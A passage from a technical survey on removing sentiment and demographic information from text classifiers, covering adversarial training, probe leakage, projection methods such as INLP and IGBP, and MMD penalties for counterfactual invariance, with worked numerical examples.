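The adversary helped with the larger collection, though it lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. With the smaller collection, it made the results slightly worse. Xia and colleagues point out that 97% of the dialect tweets in that test set were labeled toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones on which to improve. The rise in errors there amounts to about two tweets. Having so few harmless tweets can't explain the lack of improvement on the separate sample, which was large. A likelier reason is that dialect and label also nearly coincided in the training data, so an encoder could hardly discard one and keep the other.

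Satire detection has a similar problem, because most datasets label articles by publisher, as LUN does. *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (2019) describes a detector trained on almost 330,000 German articles from four regular and eleven satirical outlets, with an adversary that predicted each article's outlet. Adding the adversary lowered the F1 score for satire only from 66.5 to 66.0, while the score for identifying the outlet fell from 49.3 to 39.5, close to the 37.8 achieved by always guessing the most common outlet. In one example, the detector trained without the adversary focused on "dpo", a parody of the news agency dpa that appears only in the satirical paper *Der Postillon*, while the one trained with it focused on "series of murders".

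These figures are less conclusive than they look. The score of 49.3 comes from a classifier trained afterwards on the frozen encoder, while the 39.5 appears to be the adversary's own score, which the toy example gives reason to distrust. With a different setting of λ, the adversary attributed most articles to a rare outlet, so its recall fell to zero, and satire F1 fell to 56.6. Zero recall does not show that the adversary had no information about the outlets. The articles were also split at random, so every outlet could appear in both training and test data, and the experiment does not show whether the detector copes better with new outlets.

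Spiliopoulou, Medina Maza and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events*, tested adversarial training on events that were not in the training data. They trained a classifier to pick out urgent tweets during a disaster while removing information about which disaster a tweet was about. They trained on all but one event of a given type and tested on the one left out. For earthquakes, floods and typhoons, gradient reversal raised the F1 score for urgent tweets by 2.1 to 8.5 points across the two kinds of word vectors they tried. For attacks, a mixed group of shootings, bombings and explosions, it raised the score by 0.9 points with one kind and lowered it by 1.8 with the other. When they deliberately mixed floods with typhoons, the benefit disappeared. Adversarial training can therefore help on unseen data, but the result depends on how the training events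 are grouped.

The closest application to sentiment in fake news detection is *A Multi-Reading Habits Fusion Adversarial Network for Multi-Modal Fake News Detection* (Wang and Zhang, 2024), which covers posts with text and images. It used one adversary for the event behind a post and another for its emotion, which a separate program had labelled positive, neutral or negative. Each adversary was connected through a gradient reversal layer. Adding the adversaries raised accuracy from 81.9% to 84.0% on a Twitter dataset and from 85.8% to 90.5% on a Weibo dataset.

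Wang and Zhang removed both adversaries at once, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from emotion. They did not train a new classifier to look for leftover emotion or test on posts with an altered tone. A gain on familiar data is also an odd sign of success, because if emotion predicts falsehood in the dataset, a detector that stops using it should lose some accuracy there. The experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, in which standard training had the advantage, suggest the same. Choudhry and colleagues reported gains from doing the reverse, training the encoder to represent emotion. Either extra task may help a network learn better features for reasons that have little to do with its use of tone.

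### What a classifier trained afterwards can recover

The main objection to adversarial removal is that the adversary's failure is weak evidence that the information has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg showed this by running the leakage test on adversarially trained encoders. The new classifier in this test is often called a probe.

The experiments used an adversary to remove the race, gender or age of Twitter users, not sentiment. Predicting sentiment was one of the two main tasks, with labels taken from emojis that were then deleted from the tweets. The other was predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The race labels were a proxy based on dialect. In the basic experiments, each label split the tweets evenly and was unrelated to the others, so random guessing would score 50% on every label.

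For race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% throughout training, about what guessing would give, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. But a probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, so the representation still contained some of the information the adversary was meant to remove. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%. The same pattern held in every combination tested.

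| Main task and attribute removed | Main-task accuracy, without → with adversary | Probe accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

The adversary removed about three fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first row, but less than a fifth for gender.

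Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. On race and sentiment, none of the larger versions beat the original, though some helped with gender and age. They also raised λ as high as 5, at which point the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Finally, they trained several adversaries at once, each from a different random starting point. Using five lowered the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two slightly increased the leakage, and with ten the model could not learn the main task at all. Combining these measures gave no further improvement.

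The lag in the toy example can't be the whole explanation, because giving the adversary a head start before the encoder began to respond didn't help, and neither did periodically resetting the adversary's weights. Overfitting was another possible explanation, since the encoder might have cleaned the training tweets perfectly without learning to clean others. But probes trained on most of the training tweets and tested on the rest still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

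Rare words seem to explain part of the leakage. The tweets whose race label nearly every probe got right contained significantly rarer words than the tweets on which probes disagreed. Rare words appear so seldom in training that the adversary has few chances to change how the encoder represents them. If the same holds for sentiment, training might remove the sentiment of "terrible" from the representation long before that of "execrable". However, swapping parts between a leaky and a cleaner encoder showed that most of the leakage came from the network that processes the words in order, and less from the word vectors.

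Researchers have met the same problem in natural language inference, where a classifier can often guess the answer from the second sentence without reading the first. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, trained an adversary against this shortcut. The adversary performed poorly, as intended, but a classifier retrained on the frozen encoder did almost as well as one trained from scratch to exploit the shortcut. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63% accuracy, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. They suspect the information comes from the word vectors, which they had not updated during training.

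A second method, which swaps in unrelated first sentences and reverses the gradient on those examples, was more successful at removing the shortcut. At its stronger settings, a retrained classifier recovered less from the encoder than it could from the random encoder. But the method also made the classifier less accurate, and worse at reasoning without the shortcut. Even the version that did best in validation scored 78.3% on the ordinary test set and 55.6% on a harder set with fewer shortcuts, compared with 84.2% and 68.0% for standard training.

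Even slight leakage can be unacceptable when privacy is at stake. In *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) wanted to turn patient notes into vectors that hospitals could share. Joint training with gradient reversal never produced representations that resisted the adversary well enough, so they trained the parts in alternation instead. Like Xia and colleagues, they aimed for an adversary that guesses at random.

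### Evidence on sentiment itself

The best source of direct attempts to remove sentiment is research on text style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. Researchers often treat sentiment as the style, for example by turning a complaint about a restaurant into praise. One common design encodes the sentence as a content vector without sentiment, adds a vector for the desired sentiment, and generates a new sentence from the two. An adversary is used to keep the original sentiment out of the content vector.

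John, Mou and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, describe a system that splits the representation into a sentiment part and a content part. One loss trains each part to predict what it should contain, and an adversarial loss discourages each part from containing information that belongs in the other. They define content as the sentence's words, excluding very common words and those that carry sentiment. They report that the two parts separate well, and that the system transfers sentiment more strongly and preserves content better than earlier systems.

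*Revision in Continuous Space*, a 2019 paper on style transfer, argues that it is often easy to fool the adversary without separating style from content, citing work by Guillaume Lample. Lample's system in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) instead learns by reconstructing corrupted sentences and by back-translation, in which it converts a sentence to another style and learns to recover the original.

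The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a generator can match the new sentiment vector even if the content vector still holds the old sentiment. It can ignore the old sentiment, just as the deaf detector gives tone a weight of zero. Scores for the rewritten sentences therefore can't show that the content vector is free of sentiment, which has to be tested with a probe on the frozen vector.

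The vector also can't be cleared of all sentiment information if the content it must keep predicts sentiment. In Eisenstein's example, reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. A probe could then predict "negative" from a content vector that correctly records "sushi", even if the encoder has dropped every emotional word. This would look like leakage, although the encoder had done what its designers wanted.

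### Erasing the attribute after training

Some researchers replied to the leakage results by giving up the contest between encoder and adversary. Their methods leave the encoder frozen and edit its output. In iterative null-space projection (INLP), a developer trains a linear classifier with weights θ to predict Z from h, then removes from every h the component that this classifier uses:

h′ = h − ((h · θ)/(θ · θ))θ

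For example, with θ = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), the classifier's score is 4. The formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1), leaving h′ = (1, −1), which scores 0. Every other text also scores 0 after this edit, so the classifier can no longer separate the groups. Another classifier may still detect the attribute along a different direction, so the developer trains a new one on the edited vectors and repeats the procedure until no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance.

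Unlike adversarial training, linear methods can guarantee a limit on how well any linear classifier distinguishes emotional texts from neutral ones. If the two groups have the same average representation, any linear classifier gives them the same average score. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so replacing every score in a group with the group's average never raises the mean loss. No linear classifier can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that gives every text the same probability. LEACE, a later method, computes in a single step the smallest change to the representations that makes the averages equal.

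The guarantee covers cross-entropy but not accuracy. Suppose nine out of ten emotional texts score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while every neutral text scores 0. Both groups average 0, but if they are equally large, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of the texts correctly. For a detector with a linear output layer, equal averages mean that emotional and neutral articles get the same average score for "fake". An individual article's score can still change when someone changes its tone, and the averages can differ again if the edited vectors pass through further non-linear layers.

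*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) shows how much gender information a non-linear probe can still find after gender is removed from a set of word vectors. Before the removal, a probe could identify gender every time.

| Method | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100 | 100 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 |
| RLACE | 53.8 | 92.5 |
| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 |

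RLACE searches for the projection that makes the best possible linear classifier perform as badly as it can. IGBP extends the idea of INLP to neural networks. It trains a small network to predict the attribute, calculates the gradient of the network's score at each vector, and moves the vector along the gradient to where the network's decision boundary should be. This step is the same as INLP's when the classifier is linear, but with a neural network it is an approximation that differs from one vector to the next. The developer repeats it with newly trained networks, and the whole series must then run on every new text, which slows prediction.

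IGBP removes far more than the linear methods, but a probe accuracy of 69.9% is still well above chance. The probe was of a different type from the networks that IGBP trained against, which makes the test a fair check. The result also shows that, for any such method, success against one family of classifiers does not rule out leakage to another.

### When the label itself reveals the tone

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) presents a theoretical criticism of both projection and adversarial training. One of its proofs concerns an ideal encoder that keeps only the features needed for the main task. A probe for the unwanted attribute can then only rescale the main task's score. This probe makes mistakes unless the main-task features predict the attribute perfectly, but it can still do better than guessing whenever the label and attribute are correlated.

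In the first section's worked example, a probe can correctly predict the tone of 75% of the articles from the perfect fact-checker's verdicts alone, compared with 55% for always guessing "emotional", but this does not show that the fact-checker uses tone.

Removing tone makes the detector much less accurate in this case. If h contained no information about tone, the detector would have to label the same share of emotional and neutral articles as fake. The best it could do is to label 70% of each group fake, or 77 of the 110 emotional articles and 63 of the 90 neutral ones. Since 80 of the emotional articles and 20 of the neutral ones are actually fake, that misclassifies at least 3 emotional and 43 neutral articles. Accuracy falls from 100% to 77%, barely above the 75% of the crude rule "emotional means fake". In practice, training also minimizes the output layer's own loss, so it usually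 settles on a compromise with some leakage and some loss of accuracy. The same conflict would explain why the adversary failed on the tweets where dialect and toxicity labels almost coincided.

Developers can avoid the conflict by balancing the training set so that fake and real articles are emotional equally often, or by using a separate adversary for each class. Leakage is more meaningful on balanced data, because the verdict no longer helps predict the tone. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data in their basic experiments, so the criticism does not explain the leakage they found.

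Repeated projection has another weakness, for which Iskander and colleagues cite the same 2022 critique. Each step shortens the vectors, and if each text is represented by 768 numbers, 768 projections in independent directions would reduce every vector to zero. IGBP does not delete whole dimensions, but it still lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points when Iskander and colleagues used it in predicting people's professions from short biographies.

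### Does leakage matter if the output layer ignores it?

A detector whose verdicts ignore sentiment can still fail a probe test, because the probe may recover sentiment from its representation. This leakage shows that the information is available to the output layer, but not that the output layer uses it, so the failure doesn't matter to a reader who cares only about verdicts.

The biography experiment allows a comparison between the two. Iskander and colleagues measured the gender gap, which is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognises members of a profession, combined over 28 professions. These are their results with a frozen RoBERTa encoder:

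| Method | Accuracy | Gender gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 79.1 | 19.3 | 97.3 |
| RLACE | 78.6 | 11.8 | 90.9 |
| INLP | 76.8 | 10.7 | 81.3 |
| IGBP | 77.5 | 9.5 | 65.7 |

RLACE reduced the gap by 7.4 points, although a non-linear probe could still identify gender 91% of the time. IGBP made gender much harder to recover, but reduced the gap by only another 2.4 points. Removing the linear information accounted for most of the reduction because a linear output layer can't easily use information stored in a non-linear form. But when the encoder was fine-tuned on the task first, RLACE reduced the gap only from 14.6 to 14.2, while IGBP reduced it to 10.8. Lower leakage went with a smaller gap in both experiments, but the amount of leakage doesn't reliably predict the size of the gap.

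Elazar and Goldberg's data also suggest that an output layer can use what an adversary leaves behind. When they made race and sentiment correlated in the training tweets, accuracy on sentiment rose from 67.4% with balanced data to 79.5%, presumably because race had become a useful clue. Adversarial training cut the probe's accuracy on race from 73.5% to 60.6%, but accuracy on sentiment fell only to 76.8%. If the classifier had stopped using race, its accuracy on sentiment should have fallen to about 67.4%. It probably kept using much of the information about race that it had used before, even though the probe found relatively little.

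A probe score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether the verdicts depend on the attribute. For a fake-news detector that publishes only its verdicts, a more direct test is to change the tone of the articles and see whether the verdicts change. Even if the verdicts don't depend on the attribute, leakage matters when other people receive the vectors, as with the patient notes, or when a developer keeps the encoder and trains a new output layer on other articles. If tone and falsehood are correlated in those articles, the new layer can learn to use the tone that the old one ignored.

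## Penalising statistical dependence between prediction and sentiment

A developer who cares only about a classifier's predictions can constrain only those, not the representation. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between predictions for positive and negative texts. The method needs a sentiment label for each training text, but no rewritten texts or second network. The penalty has two versions, and the right one depends on how the labels arose. The wrong version can make a classifier more sensitive to sentiment than using no penalty.

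The goal is counterfactual invariance, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), which nobody can check directly in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a property that every counterfactually invariant classifier must have and that one can check in such data.

### Splitting the text by cause and effect

Sentiment could affect too many features of a review to list, including its length, detail and vocabulary. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the text into three parts according to their causal links with the sentiment Z and the label Y.

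The *tone-free part* is whatever would stay the same if the sentiment changed, such as the product under review. The *inert part* may change with the sentiment but has no causal link to the label. If voters don't care whether a review is favourable, the choice between "great" and "bad" is in this part. The *overlap* is linked to both the sentiment and the label. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful.

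A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the tone-free part of the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that this part is well defined whenever Z takes discrete values, such as positive and negative. However, if enthusiasm makes reviews more detailed, an invariant classifier must ignore the extra detail, even though it makes the reviews more helpful.

### Whether the label comes before or after the text

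Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text is a cause of the label. Veitch and colleagues call this the causal direction. Sentiment and votes can be associated because of the overlap, but also for reasons unrelated to the text's effect on readers. One is confounding, where something else influences both. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also click "helpful" more often. Another is selection, where the way the data were collected creates the association. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in the dataset.

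In the anti-causal direction, the label comes before the text. For example, a film critic decides on a star rating, Y, and then writes a review to explain it. Z is the film's genre, and a classifier might change its predicted rating when someone replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant". Confounding and selection can occur here too. Genre can also become informative about the rating once the text mentions Sandler, if he tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres.

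Veitch and colleagues also call an association *purely spurious* if the rest of the text, including the overlap, adds no information about the label once the sentiment and the tone-free part are known.

### What ordinary data can reveal

An invariant classifier uses only the tone-free part of the text, so its predictions are independent of sentiment whenever that part is. The causal structure determines whether it is. The main theorem covers three cases, and the last row of the table shows a combination it leaves out.

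| How the label arose | Why sentiment and label go together | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The label shaped the text | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| The text led to the label | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The text led to the label | Selection only, purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| The text led to the label | Confounding and selection | No condition derived |

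In the anti-causal direction, the label connects the tone-free part and the sentiment. A critic's rating influences what the review says about the film, and ratings correlate with genre. Comparing only reviews with the same rating breaks this connection, so the condition holds "given Y". In the causal direction with confounding only, the tone-free part and the sentiment are not connected, so the predictions must be independent of sentiment across the whole dataset.

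Fairness researchers use the same conditions when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. They call f(X) ⊥ Z "demographic parity" and f(X) ⊥ Z given Y "equalised odds". The two usually conflict. According to Veitch and colleagues, counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

### The two penalties

The penalty has to measure how far apart two distributions of predictions are. Let a stand for a prediction on a negative text and b for a prediction on a positive one. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference in averages that any function g from a limited class G can produce:

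MMD = sup over g in G of (E[g(a)] − E[g(b)])

The limit on G stops g from exaggerating tiny differences. Nobody has to search for the best g, because a kernel k, which measures the similarity of two predictions, gives the answer directly:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²)

Here a and a′ are two independent predictions on negative texts, and b and b′ are two independent predictions on positive texts. The kernel equals 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as the predictions move apart, at a rate set by σ. The formula therefore compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between groups. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

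Suppose a classifier answers only 0 or 1, and answers 1 for 70% of negative texts and 30% of positive ones. With σ = 1, two different answers have a similarity of 0.607. The average similarity is 0.835 within each group and 0.772 between them, so MMD² = 0.126 and the MMD is about 0.35. When the answers are only 0 or 1, the MMD is always proportional to the gap between the two rates, here 0.4, so simple examples can use the gap instead.

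Veitch and colleagues define the penalties for two labels and two sentiments:

marginal penalty = MMD between f(X) for Z = 0 and f(X) for Z = 1

conditional penalty = the same MMD among texts with Y = 0, plus the same MMD among texts with Y = 1

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times one of these penalties. The theory does not require MMD, and an adversary could enforce the same independence.

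Veitch and colleagues computed the MMD on the logarithms of BERT's predicted probabilities, in batches of 1,024 texts, with λ between 0 and 128. The large batches matter because the conditional penalty splits each batch into four groups. In most of their training data, the smallest groups each contain about 15% of the texts, or roughly 154 per batch. A batch of 16 would contain only two or three texts from each of these groups, too few to estimate a distribution.

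A simpler penalty acts on individual words. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, labelled words by hand as causal or spurious and penalised the weights of the spurious ones more heavily. In their classifier, which predicts sentiment, this cut the weight of "Spielberg" from 0.874 to 0.290. The method suits a model with one weight per word, but it is much harder to apply to the sentiment of a whole text, because no single word determines it.

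### How the wrong penalty punishes a correct classifier

In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a review whether the product had the tag "Clothing". The task is anti-causal, since the product shapes the review. They arranged the data so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the tag.

A perfect classifier predicts "clothing" for 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones, because those are the true shares of clothing reviews. Its marginal gap is therefore 0.4. Both conditional gaps are 0, because it predicts "clothing" for every clothing review and for no others, regardless of sentiment. Only the marginal penalty therefore penalises these correct predictions.

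The classifier must start making mistakes to bring the marginal gap to zero. Suppose 30 of 100 positive reviews and 70 of 100 negative reviews are about clothing. The classifier could label 50 in each group as "clothing" by wrongly giving 20 positive reviews that label and wrongly withholding it from 20 negative ones. Its accuracy would fall to 80%, the highest possible when the label is equally common in both groups.

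| Classifier | Accuracy | Marginal gap | Sum of conditional gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best with equal shares | 80% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Uses sentiment only | 70% | 1 | 2 |
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier with equal shares also has to use sentiment, since it must lean towards "clothing" for positive reviews and away from it for negative ones. The perfect classifier did not need to use sentiment, so in this case a penalty meant to remove the influence of sentiment introduces it.

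The conditional penalty can go wrong in the same way when the text comes before the label. Suppose book reviews are upbeat and attract "helpful" votes whatever their content. Among reviews with many votes, the negative ones are less likely to be about books, so they tend to have better content. A classifier that judged content alone would score them higher than positive reviews with as many votes, and the conditional penalty would penalise it for this even though it ignores sentiment.

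### Experiments with artificial and real sentiment

Veitch and colleagues first tested the penalties on an artificial attribute, Z, that they could change perfectly. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first 20 tokens of each, and used a high or low star rating as the label. They set Z by coin toss and wrote it into the text by adding a suffix to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. They then resampled the reviews until 30% of those with Z = 1 and 70% of those with Z = 0 had high ratings. This left 13,315 training reviews.

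Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual version of each test review. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the structure is anti-causal and the conditional penalty should work better, which it did. At the conditional penalty's best setting, 1.4% of predicted labels changed when the suffix did, compared with 2.8% for the marginal penalty. The conditional penalty also had little effect on accuracy with familiar data. A strong enough marginal penalty also made predictions more stable, but it left accuracy on familiar data very low.

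This experiment tests the theory but not sentiment invariance, because Z is a meaningless suffix. In two further experiments, Veitch and colleagues made sentiment the nuisance attribute, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. The anti-causal clothing-tag task had 157,616 training reviews, and the causal task, predicting whether a review was helpful, had 58,393.

In the helpfulness data, a review counted as helpful if it had more than a certain number of votes. They created the correlation by choosing a different threshold for each sentiment, so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones qualified. This gave them precise control over the correlation. In natural data, a correlation might instead come from the books themselves or from upbeat reviewers. The experiment shows that the marginal penalty can counter a known, artificial link between sentiment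 and helpfulness, but natural confounding may be harder to counter.

To test the classifiers, Veitch and colleagues replaced each adjective on a list of positive words with a random one from a list of negative words, and vice versa, then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The marginal penalty made the helpfulness classifier less sensitive to these swaps, and the conditional penalty did the same for the clothing classifier. But the marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive than it was with no penalty, probably because it had to use sentiment to equalise the groups, though the experiment does not establish this.

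The swaps change only listed adjectives, so a classifier could pass this test and still react to sentiment expressed in other ways, such as "I sent them back the same day". Star ratings are also an imperfect proxy for sentiment, since a reviewer may praise a pair of boots but give one star for late delivery.

Veitch and colleagues repeated the comparison on natural language inference, where sentences with words such as "not" are much more likely to have the label "contradiction". The annotators wrote each sentence to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on standard training. When λ was too high, the classifier predicted the same label for every example, so its predictions were independent of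 negation but its accuracy on the worst combination was zero.

### When the correlation shifts

Passing a swap test is useful mainly if it helps the classifier on data where sentiment and label are related differently than in training. Veitch and colleagues therefore built test sets in which the share of positive reviews labelled helpful (Y = 1) ranged from low to high. In each set, the shares for positive and negative reviews added up to 100%. A rule that labels every negative review helpful and every positive review unhelpful is right 70% of the time on the training data, where 30% of positive reviews are helpful. Its accuracy falls to 50% when half of positive reviews are helpful, and to 20% when 80% are.

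Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier's accuracy fell steeply along the same path. At 80% it did worse than chance, so the classifier must have relied heavily on sentiment. For both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy on shifted data. It also lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training set, because the classifier could no longer use the correlation.

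A second theorem gives conditions under which this should work. When they hold, the counterfactually invariant classifier with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant classifier on the new data. The new data must have the same causal structure and the same overall share of each label as the training data, and may differ only in confounding or selection. These conditions are enough in the anti-causal direction, because reviews with a given label have the same mix of tone-free content in both datasets, so the content is equally good evidence of the label in both.

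The causal direction needs stronger assumptions. The association must be purely spurious and come from selection alone or from confounding alone. If it comes from confounding, the effects of the confounder and the tone-free part on the label must also be additive. Without this assumption, a classifier might learn something that holds only for one mix of products. For example, detail might make book reviews more helpful but make clothing reviews tedious without making them more helpful. The value of detail would then depend on the share of book reviews in the dataset, so a classifier trained on one mix could not learn the right value for another.

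The requirement about label shares is easy to overlook. Veitch and colleagues met it by keeping half the labels positive in all their shifted review tests. The balanced fake-news datasets are half fake, but a detector in everyday use will probably see a different share. The guarantee does not cover that change, even if the detector is perfectly invariant. The guarantee also requires true invariance, which the penalties only approximate.

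The invariant classifier is not always the safest choice either. Suppose reviewers use the phrase "flattering fit" only when they are pleased with clothes. The phrase then proves that the product is clothing, however sentiment and product type are correlated. But it would disappear if the review became negative, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it, and a classifier that used it would do better on every dataset. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance if the association between sentiment and label is purely spurious and the two are never perfectly correlated. "Flattering fit" breaks the purely spurious condition because it depends on both sentiment and product type and contains real information about the label.

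Bansal and Sharma raise the same objection against invariance in general, and this version of it can be checked against a causal model. Invariance is the best protection against an unknown shift when sentiment and the features it affects provide no lasting evidence about the label. If some of those features do provide lasting evidence, the developer gives up accuracy for stability.

### Independence does not guarantee invariance

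Every invariant classifier satisfies the independence condition for its causal structure, but some classifiers that satisfy the condition, such as the tone-and-topic detector, are not invariant. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of ordinary data, and describe independence as, in a sense, the closest available substitute for invariance.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how far a classifier can be from invariant even when its predictions are statistically independent of sentiment. Suppose a classifier marks half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones as helpful. Each review is one of four types: the classifier would call it helpful in either tone, unhelpful in either tone, helpful only if positive, or helpful only if negative. If every review belongs to one of the first two types, the classifier is invariant. If it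 would call half of the reviews helpful only when positive and the other half only when negative, changing the tone flips every prediction. The observed rates are 50% in both cases and in any mixture of the two.

With other rates, there is a minimum number of verdicts that must stay the same when the sentiment changes. If the classifier marks 30% of each group as helpful, that minimum is 40% of reviews. The minimum comes from the rates, but Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions alone limits how often a prediction would change. They also show that exactly invariant models form a vanishingly small set among all the models that fit the conditions, in the sense that a model picked at random would almost never be one of them.

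They also show that, in almost all models of data made up of discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions give the same output for every input. This looks discouraging for text, since a change of tone can alter every number BERT computes.

Text may be one of the exceptions, however. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which a variable is 0 or 1 when Z is 0, and 2 or 3 when Z is 1. Z changes the number but never affects whether it is odd or even, so a function that depends only on whether the number is odd or even is invariant. Text is similar because people can state the same fact in different tones. "Lovely boots, but they run narrow" and "Horrible boots, and they run narrow" report the same problem with the fit. Such exceptions are rare among randomly chosen models, but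 this may not apply to languages, which are not randomly chosen.

The experiments and the theorems are therefore compatible. When the penalty matched the structure, classifiers with lower dependence were also less sensitive to adjective swaps, perhaps because networks rarely learn rules as contrived as the tone-and-topic detector's. But a low MMD alone is not evidence of invariance, so a developer who needs invariance still has to test the classifier on altered texts.

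### Looking for a sufficient condition

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, object that enforcing a condition that invariance implies may not bring a classifier any closer to invariance. They offer a condition that guarantees invariance. The predictions must be independent of both the nuisance attribute and certain other variables, given a set of variables that block every non-causal link. Their definition of invariance is somewhat weaker than that of Veitch and colleagues, because it compares distributions of predictions among cases with the same observed values, not predictions for each individual case.

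The guarantee also needs the strong assumption that two different hidden influences never produce the same observed value under the same circumstances, so that one could in principle work back from the data to the hidden influences. For the text problems that Veitch and colleagues studied, Quinzan and colleagues must further assume that sentiment and label have no unobserved common cause, which rules out the confounding that the marginal penalty was designed for. They report that their method performs about as well as the earlier one even when this last assumption fails. Their main experiments used simulated numbers, simple images of shapes, and census records, not text.

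Their penalty also requires a lot of computation, because it estimates dependence at each value of the blocking variables. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduced a measure of conditional independence that requires less, and tested it on an earlier version of their benchmarks.

Their advice on choosing the strength of the penalty applies equally to λ. Because λ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance, the data cannot determine it. They suggest training without a penalty first, deciding how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, and then searching for the strongest penalty that stays within that limit. For instance, a developer who starts at 92% accuracy and accepts a loss of up to five points would choose the largest λ that keeps accuracy at 87% or more.

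### More than two levels of sentiment

Sentiment labels often have more than two values. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapted the MMD penalty to reward models, which score the answers of large language models according to human preferences. Their nuisance attributes included answer length, so they sorted answers into bins and summed the MMD over every pair of bins. A sentiment penalty could sum over pairs of star ratings in the same way. Five ratings would give ten pairs, or twenty if the penalty treated two label classes separately, and each group in a batch would be smaller.

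Their causal graph implies that the penalty should be marginal, but they also tried a conditional version, applied separately to the answers people preferred and the answers people rejected. They reasoned that a model's ability to produce the preferred answers matters most in practice. This argument is practical rather than causal, which suggests that even researchers who draw a causal graph may not want to rely on it alone.

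Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, work with open-ended answers, which have no class labels to compare. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and penalise half the squared difference between the average rewards of the two sets of answers. This penalty compares only averages, whereas MMD with a Gaussian kernel compares whole distributions. They first label each pair by whether race or gender matters to the request, and apply the penalty only to pairs where it does not.

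### Choosing the causal structure

All of these penalties depend on knowing how the data arose. One alternative is invariant risk minimisation, which Grunenwald and colleagues compared with standard training. It uses several training sources, and its penalty measures how much the loss on each source would fall if the classifier's output were rescaled for that source alone. The method works only if the spurious correlation varies between sources while the useful evidence stays the same. Veitch and colleagues' method needs only one source, but it requires sentiment labels and knowledge of the causal structure.

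Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the structure from the data. Their program considers three possible independence conditions and measures how badly a representation violates each one while still predicting the label. A condition that fits the data can hold without much loss of accuracy, but one that doesn't fit forces the representation to discard useful information. The program gradually puts more weight on the condition that is easiest to satisfy.

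This also requires several sources that differ in particular ways. The reported tests used simulated data and images, and the conditions concern the source of an example instead of its sentiment. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating source and sentiment as the same thing. If reviews come from several websites, the website is the source and the star rating may be Z, and we might not want a prediction to stay the same when the website changes. A structure learned from differences between websites would not necessarily show which sentiment penalty to use.

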